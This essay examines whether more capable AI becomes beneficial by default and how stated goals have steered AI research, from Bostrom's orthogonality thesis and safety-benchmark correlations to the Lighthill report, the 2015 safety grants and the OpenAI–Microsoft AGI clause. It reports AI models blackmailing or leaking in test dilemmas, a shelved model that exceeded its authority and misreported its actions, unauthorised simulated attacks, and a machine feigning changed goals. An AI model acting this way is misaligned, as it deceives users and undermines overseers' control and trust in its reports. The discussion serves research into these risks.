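The main views of what AI should aim at differ most on whether machines become more beneficial simply by becoming more capable. If they do, a researcher who raises a benchmark score is already serving the public, the field doesn't need a separate goal, and it may not matter that so few AI papers are about safety. Otherwise, somebody has to work on benefit directly.

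### Why capability might bring benefit with it

Companies can't easily sell a machine that ignores its users. A hospital will return a robot that delivers blood samples to the wrong ward, so the manufacturer has to fix such faults to stay in business. A company that only wants to make money might therefore end up doing much the same work as one whose mission is to benefit humanity.

More capable models also understand instructions better. If a nurse tells a modern language model to get the samples to the laboratory as fast as possible, it can infer that she wants them intact and doesn't want anyone knocked over on the way. This partly answers Russell's argument about wrong objectives, because people no longer have to spell out everything they care about. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) doubt that capability makes AI safe overall, but they accept that more capable systems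 are less likely to cause random accidents.

A manufacturer whose product causes harm may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Most developers would want to avoid serious harm anyway. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, points out that if machines with good motives are about as easy to build as others, most developers will build them, because very few software engineers want to destroy the world.

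These pressures work best when the customer suffers the harm and notices it. A chatbot that flatters people may keep its customers because it flatters them, and the people in a crowd are not customers of the company that sells software for watching them. Courts can make a company pay for damage traceable to it, but only up to what the company is worth.

### Bostrom's claim that any goal can go with any intelligence

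The argument that more capable machines are not beneficial by default usually starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any final ...". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A program that finds the fastest route for an ambulance can also find it for a getaway car. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than any person could likewise have almost any goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine couldn't have a very complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

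One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, in which case a moral belief alone would not make the machine act. Bostrom thinks his thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could outweigh a moral belief. A machine might also plan superbly but lack the ability people use to grasp moral facts.

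Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show that someone can be good at planning and still have strange goals. Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain on every day of the week except Tuesday, and would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but his argument requires only that the man can carry out his plans skilfully.

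Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the strongest published objection. They examine the argument that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity because it would escape human control and could have any goal. They accept both premises but think the two use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon's reasoning is easiest to see with a program that plays the board game Go. A program that only searches for good moves is not dangerous, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They argue that a machine able to reason this broadly should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth killing for. People can question their goals, and it seems arbitrary to assume that a superintelligent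 machine could work out everything else but couldn't do the same.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal but would need some standard for judging it, and the only standard it has is that same goal. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep the goal it has. Häggström concedes that his reply is less secure if there are objective moral truths.

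He also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that cases like this refute the claim that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in every environment. Such cases don't refute the weaker claim that almost any combination is possible in some environment.

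People who expect more capable machines to be beneficial by default can argue that companies, customers and courts could reward machines for having good goals. But a machine that understood this pressure would also have a reason to pretend that its goals had changed.

Häggström's reply works well for a machine with one clear goal. It is less convincing for a language model, which may have conflicting tendencies, as people do. But even Müller and Cannon think that a machine that cannot question its goals could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. So their objection weakens one argument for the risk of human extinction, but it does not show that capable machines will be beneficial.

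### From what is possible to what is likely

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, and he notes that it doesn't imply that any particular combination would be easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that readers often overlook this. In a small, informal poll, its author asked what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, which would be a much stronger claim. Height and weight, for example, tend to go together even though a tall person can weigh very little.

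Bostrom claimed that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Language models have made this less obvious, since they learn about human values from their training text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

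This may be a good account of animals, but it doesn't settle how a language model will behave, because a model learns from text about both honesty and fraud. Researchers need to run experiments to find out whether models behave better as they become more capable.

### InstructGPT

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI provided an early test in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models made by training the company's language model GPT-3 further on human feedback. People who compared the answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

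GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the smallest InstructGPT model and had learned a great deal, but its developers had trained it only to continue text. Someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a child might get a list of similar requests. Making a model larger did not by itself make it do what people wanted, and a fairly small amount of training to follow instructions helped much more.

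Both sides can cite this result. OpenAI had to train the model specifically to be helpful, which counts against the idea that more capable models are automatically more beneficial. But OpenAI was selling access to its models and so had a commercial reason to do that training, as defenders of the market would expect. The experiment also measured whether people liked the answers, which may differ from whether the answers benefited them. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when explicitly instructed to be toxic, so following instructions better is a benefit only if the instructions are good.

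### Which safety scores rise with capability

Developers have since tested their models on many safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues suspected that some of these mainly measure capability under another name, which would allow a company to present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". To look for it, they took the following steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread.
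2. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted total that best captured the differences between the models. This total, the capability score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when there are no ties,

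ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability more strongly than this is hard to distinguish from a capability test.

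| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations** | 0.82 |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | 0.81 |
| **Giving good answers in conversation** | 0.79 |
| **Avoiding stereotypes and discrimination (two tests)** | 0.29 and 0.33 |
| **Being confident only when right** | 0.20 |
| **Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards (three tests)** | −0.28 to −0.43 |
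| **Behaving ethically in text adventure games** | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| **Not telling users what they want to hear** | −0.67 |
| **Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests)** | −0.81 to −0.88 |

More capable models did better on tests of knowing what is true or right, but often did worse on tests of what they would do. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction between knowledge and tendencies cautiously. They warn against relying on it without measurement, because plausible arguments had predicted the results poorly.

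The high correlations are partly good news. If more capable models are better at avoiding misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the improvement is called. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave problems that shrink as models improve to the rest of the field, and work on those that persist or grow. They also point out that these benefits don't show that overall risk is falling, since the same models have more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

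A correlation across models doesn't establish that capability caused the difference, since the companies with the most computing power may also train their models differently. For flattery, Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation in models that had not yet had any chat training, which suggests that training on human approval doesn't fully explain it. Their study covers only models from 2024 and earlier, some of them tiny by present standards.

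### Newer models

Later studies have mostly found a weak relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how inclined models were to take dangerous actions with their ratings on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10, which accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and much safer than most models ranked above it.

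Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used several measures of conduct. They first tested about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by scores on two knowledge tests. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional dilemmas (−0.44), and hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08).

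Wang and colleagues then added more models, for a total of about 40, and the results became more favourable. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. In the older models that Ren and colleagues tested, resistance to jailbreaks had fallen as capability rose. The tests were different, but the change is what we would expect if developers had worked on jailbreaks in the meantime.

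The improvement is uncertain because the plausible range for each change includes zero. Wang and colleagues ran each test once per model and call their analyses exploratory. They also say the data don't show whether newer models behave differently because they are newer.

Wang and colleagues' most useful finding may be that models of similar capability differed in safety depending on who made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. On the first test, Mistral Large had the highest rate of blackmail or leaks, at 85 per cent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest, at 1 per cent. OpenAI's model was also the more capable of the two, contrary to the overall trend. This supports the idea that a model's conduct depends heavily on its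 developer's choices, though each developer contributed only a few models.

Comparing models from the same developer reduces the effect of differences between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI applies abstract human rights to people's actual lives, includes several such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Neither of the more capable models had a comparably large lead on avoiding harm.

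### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes exceeded its authority without checking with the user, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

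Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Users want a model that keeps trying, so this counts as progress on doing what people intend. But such a model may also try to get past a limit that somebody set on purpose. Jain described the choice as a trade-off.

This is a clear example of a capable model behaving in a way its own developer found unacceptable. It also counts against the simplest version of the market argument, because the improvement customers would notice first came with a fault they might not notice at all, especially if the model misreported its actions.

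Defenders of the market can answer that OpenAI found the problem and held the model back, as a company should if it expects customers, courts and governments to punish it for harm. But the decision came under unusual public scrutiny, after several incidents in which AI systems had exceeded their limits during testing, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do without that scrutiny. The press also disagreed about how final the decision was. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, treated it as a cancellation, while Mint called it a pause in its headline.

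OpenAI had already released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. So a model can pass its developer's tests and still behave worse than its predecessors in some respects.

### What would settle the question

Most existing studies compare finished products, which differ in capability, training data and safety work all at once. A better experiment would be to train models of several sizes in the same way, with the same amount of safety training, and test how they behave. If the larger models were consistently more honest and followed instructions more closely, that would be strong evidence that more capable models are more beneficial by default. If their behaviour stayed the same or got worse, developers would need to increase their safety work as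 their models improved. Only the developers of the most capable models can easily run this experiment on them.

The tests would have to measure tendencies instead of knowledge, for example by comparing a model's account of what it did with a record of its actions. They would also have to stay unpublished and unchanged from one model to the next, or developers could train for them. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would at least show when a better score only reflects a more capable model.

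Even a perfect measure of a model's conduct would leave out how much people use the model and how much damage each mistake does. Suppose an assistant exceeds its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks and its successor does so in 1 per cent. If people give the first assistant 1,000 tasks and the second 10,000, the number of violations rises from 20 to 100. If each task is worth £10 and each violation costs £100, the second assistant is still more beneficial, with a net value of £90,000 compared with £8,000. But if people also give it access to more of their systems, so that each violation costs £1,000, its net value falls to zero.

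Checking whether markets and law are enough would also require recording who is harmed. Customers can punish a company whose assistant deletes their files. If each new model did less harm to customers but no less to everyone else, commercial pressure would be protecting only customers.

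## How a stated goal changes what gets researched

If commercial pressure mainly protects customers, benefits to other people depend on researchers and funders aiming for them. Many have said since 2015 that they do. A stated goal changes research only if it affects a decision, such as which project gets a grant, which test a team tries to win, which papers a conference accepts or what a contract allows. Stated goals have affected each of these kinds of decision in at least one documented case, though other things were usually changing at the same time.

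### Lighthill's three categories

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the research into three categories by its long-term purpose and judged each by a different standard.

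| Category | Purpose | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: advanced automation** | To replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print | What ordinary engineering had achieved in the same period | Some respectable successes, but fewer than researchers had hoped |
| **B: building robots** | To mimic human abilities without doing useful work, and so link A and C | Its own aims, and its value to A and C | Failing |
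| **C: computer studies of the nervous system** | To explain how brains and minds work | Data from psychology and neurobiology | Some respectable successes, but fewer than researchers had hoped |

The standard for category A was demanding but achievable. Lighthill compared AI with a British automatic landing system, built by conventional methods, whose makers had to convince regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million times. Researchers in category B, which included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table, instead had to show that their work helped someone else's work.

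Anyone who wanted to build general intelligence for its own sake therefore belonged in the category with the weakest defence. In his 1974 review of Lighthill's report, John McCarthy described AI as a science independent of applications and complained that taking the report's categories seriously would make most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, had drawn a map very similar to Lighthill's for the Council in the 1960s, with computing at one end, the brain at the other and a bridge between them. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, thinks Lighthill must have based his map on Michie's, directly or indirectly. Michie had put machine intelligence at the computing end, near the bridge, but Lighthill put much of the same work on the bridge itself and then argued that it was failing to connect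 the two ends.

Lighthill predicted that if work in category B kept failing, it would lose prestige and eventually funding. He was writing for the people who controlled that funding, and by the usual account, support for AI research then ended at most British universities. Michie's position at Edinburgh weakened, and Lighthill later claimed that the changes there had helped AI to flourish.

The report probably wasn't the only cause. Agar found that the Council had steered Lighthill at the outset, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the Council was already worried about costs. Other departments at Edinburgh resented a group that did so much research and so little teaching. American funders, who had not commissioned Lighthill, were also losing patience with AI. So some British projects would probably have lost their grants even without the report.

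Lighthill's view of what science is for seems to have influenced which projects suffered. According to Agar, he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone who valued general methods might have looked at the same disappointing results and recommended patience. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, the government's response to Japanese competition. Much of the programme's AI work carried the label "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

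### The grants of 2015

Funders can also use a stated goal to start research. After the 2015 open letter on beneficial AI, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund the kind of work the letter's signatories had called for. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the grants to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, "as opposed to the standard goal of making AI more capable".

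Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. At the higher figure, the average grant was about $189,000 for up to three years' work. The largest was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

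The money paid for several quite different kinds of work:

- Three projects had machines learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour.
- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University on systems that notice when they face something their designers did not anticipate.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, built simplified models of machines that don't resist correction.
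- Other recipients studied jobs, autonomous weapons and public policy, including at a new centre run jointly from Oxford and Cambridge.
- AI Impacts, whose surveys are now the main evidence on researchers' attitudes to safety, received money to study when human-level AI might arrive.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, exaggerated when he told Malay Mail (2015) that all the investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent. Engineers had long worked on verifying software, and philosophers on machine ethics. Still, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why the funder added $1,186,000, describes the competition as the first formal one in the field.

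Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would. It was more confident that its own contribution had made a difference, because Musk's share was fixed at $6 million and the organisers would otherwise have had to turn down good proposals. It noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants had withdrawn, perhaps because the applications were long and the grants small.

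Stuart Russell led one of the projects on learning what people value, and he and his colleagues introduced assistance games the following year. Russell had proposed the forerunner of these games, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998, so this line of work began before the grant. The grant may still have helped him do the work sooner or hire more people.

Paul Christiano, who led another, published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Developers later used the technique to turn language models into successful products. Funders had backed Christiano to make AI beneficial, and he also helped make it more useful and easier to sell. Dario Amodei, who was one of his co-authors in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, had advised Open Philanthropy on the first round of applications.

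### What chess did to AI

A goal such as "make machines intelligent" is too broad for a researcher to know what to work on next. A benchmark gives researchers something specific to work towards by replacing the goal with a score. Early AI researchers often used chess as a benchmark because it requires planning and judging positions, its rules are exact, and anyone can see who won.

Lighthill also noted that large computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess programs, because a spectacular victory over a strong human player would help sell their machines. In 1972 the best programs played like good members of an English county club. He thought most of their skill came from the people who designed the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as which pieces remain. The computer mainly applied the formula quickly to many possible moves.

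Faster computers then made this method much stronger. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. McCarthy was disappointed. In *AI as Sport*, a review he wrote for Science that year, he recalled the saying that chess was the Drosophila of AI, a reference to the fruit flies that geneticists breed to study heredity. He thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

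McCarthy complained that chess competition had rewarded winning over understanding. People play well while considering very few moves, and a program that did the same might have taught researchers how to decide what is worth thinking about. The historian Nathan Ensmenger similarly argued in 2012 that the choice of chess as AI's experimental subject encouraged researchers to concentrate on deep search.

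Go offers a rough comparison. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess (35⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴). Researchers also couldn't write a good evaluation function for Go. To win, they had to look for other methods, and the ones that eventually worked relied on learning.

That supports McCarthy's view that the choice of test affects the science. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. So learning could also produce strong chess programs. Competitors had little reason to try it while search kept winning, and in the 1990s they also lacked the computing power to make it work. It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered more.

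### A leaderboard for what people like

Benchmark designers know about this problem and sometimes use it deliberately. Chollet, for example, designed ARC-AGI to draw researchers towards efficient learning. Others have tried to make scores reflect what users want. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies have used in their publicity.

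In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots. The version people could download ranked much lower when the site tested it. The cause of the difference is unusually clear, because Meta itself said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues published the same month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result gets an advantage from luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Researchers could spend months raising a model's rank this way without making it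 any more useful.

Chatbot Arena's score comes closer to measuring public benefit than a chess rating does, because it records which answers people choose. But it doesn't measure whether an answer is true or good for the person who asked. A visitor who spends a minute comparing two answers about a medicine will usually notice which is friendlier, but may miss that it gives the wrong dose.

### NeurIPS asks about consequences

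In 2020 the NeurIPS conference tried to make researchers think about what their work was for by requiring papers to include a statement of broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply.

The following year the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed possible harms to society. Others covered the limits of their results, whether others could reproduce them, and the treatment of people who took part in experiments. Authors could answer "no" or "not applicable", and an honest "no" was not by itself a reason to reject a paper.

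Because the requirement lasted only a year in its original form, the 2020 statements are a useful record of how researchers respond when they have to write about consequences. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues examined a sample of them in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed greatly in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they mentioned harms as well as benefits.

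For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They concluded that requiring such statements calls for better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. A careful account of a method's dangers could worry reviewers, so it was safer for authors to write a few vague sentences about helping society.

These studies show that the rule changed what authors wrote, but not that it changed what anyone researched. There is good reason to doubt that it did, because by the time authors wrote the statement, they had already chosen the problem, run the experiments and written most of the paper. A few may have chosen their next project differently, but nobody has compared authors who had to write a statement with similar researchers who didn't.

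Researchers at Stanford University had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive certain internal grants. The review required them to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that it had covered 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said that it had influenced the design of their project. People may exaggerate the influence of a process that their university runs, but the review came early enough for these researchers to change their plans.

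### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies can also write a goal into a contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would therefore end when OpenAI achieved AGI, which gave both companies a large financial interest in what the term meant. OpenAI's public definition, machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is too vague for that purpose because lawyers could dispute what counts as "most".

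OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure, based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

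Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company with a billion customers could make $100 billion in five years by earning $20 a year from each, perhaps with an ordinary chatbot. Another company might build a machine that could do every job, yet make no profit because competitors sold similar machines cheaply. But the $100 billion figure made some sense as a contract term, because it prevented OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off by announcing AGI before investors had a realistic prospect of being paid.

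In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised the arrangement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it would lose much less from a declaration than before (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

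Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining reasons to care whether AGI had been reached. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the same interpretation. The announcement doesn't mention AGI and relies instead on dates, which don't need a panel to verify them.

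No public evidence shows that the $100 billion figure changed what OpenAI researched, since the company had plenty of other reasons to want profits. A less famous term probably did affect research. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it previously could not. Little more than a week later, Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence".

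The timing strongly suggests that the contract had held Microsoft back. But Microsoft presumably asked for the change because it already wanted to do the work, and it had begun training its own models before the agreement. It also accepted a limit on the computing power it could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology, though the limit was far above what the leading models of the time had needed.

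### Objectives in law

Legislators have also had to define AI, and have mostly avoided saying how intelligent it must be. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich democracies, adopted a definition covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD's experts had drawn on Russell and Norvig's textbook, so the standard model passed more or less directly from teaching into international policy.

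In 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to refer to "explicit or implicit objectives". A language model's designers don't write down everything it tends to do, and some of its aims may come from its training data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words. Neither definition requires the objective to be good, which is sensible in a law that has to cover both harmful and helpful systems.

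The AI Act affects developers more through how it classifies systems. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants can count as high-risk while a similar program for ranking holiday photographs does not. Developers therefore have to decide what a product is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to do. The Act has separate rules for models that can serve many purposes.

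But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It could still influence research indirectly if companies avoid projects that would lead to heavily regulated products. This is a reasonable prediction, but the effect has not yet been documented.

### Computers, company money and careers

Stated goals may not matter very much, because researchers need computers, salaries and jobs for their students, and whoever supplies these may have more influence over what gets researched than any letter or law.

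Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in Science in 2023.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **New AI PhDs who went to work in industry** | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| **Papers at leading conferences with an industry author** | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| **Largest AI models that came from industry** | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
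| **Leading benchmark results that involved industry** | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Who leads the field depends on the measure. In 2020 most conference papers still had no author from industry, but companies built nearly all the largest models. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that industry produced almost 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, while universities remained the main source of the most highly cited research. So academics can still set the direction of research when their ideas can be tested without a very large computer.

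Companies could fund a high share of research without changing its direction, if they paid for what academics would have done anyway. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, offers some evidence that they do change it. It found that company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and to do less work on other methods, on AI's effects on society and on applications such as health. This may partly be because companies hired people who already had these interests, but such hiring could still influence what students choose to study, since those who want well-paid jobs can see which interests companies hire for.

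Hardware can also affect what gets researched without anyone intending it to. Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. Neural networks became much more practical once researchers could run them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. Demand for those games helped neural networks more than many funders of AI did, although the people buying them were not pursuing any goal for the field.

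The 2015 grants were tiny compared with these forces. They totalled $7 million over three years, or about $2.3 million a year. Ahmed and colleagues report that non-defence US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion, though much of that did not go on research. The grants could not have redirected the whole field, but they seem to have made a large difference to a subject that had almost no funding of its own.

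Money doesn't explain the British case as easily, because the Science Research Council had funds and decided who should get them based on a judgement about purpose. A company's goals can also affect its research. In 2020 Google was far richer than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, but OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was about ten times as large as any earlier language model of its kind. OpenAI's researchers thought larger models might lead to general intelligence, which probably made them more willing to take the risk, though they also needed Microsoft's billion dollars.

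A stated goal has had the clearest effects where ignoring it meant losing a grant or breaking a contract. The NeurIPS statements and the legal definitions put much less pressure on researchers. Company money and computing costs are constant pressures, and they outweigh all four of these influences for anyone who wants to train a leading model. They matter less in cheaper research. An average grant from the 2015 competition could support a researcher working on the theory of assistance games for a year or two, while outside estimates put the cost of a single GPT-3 training run at several million dollars.
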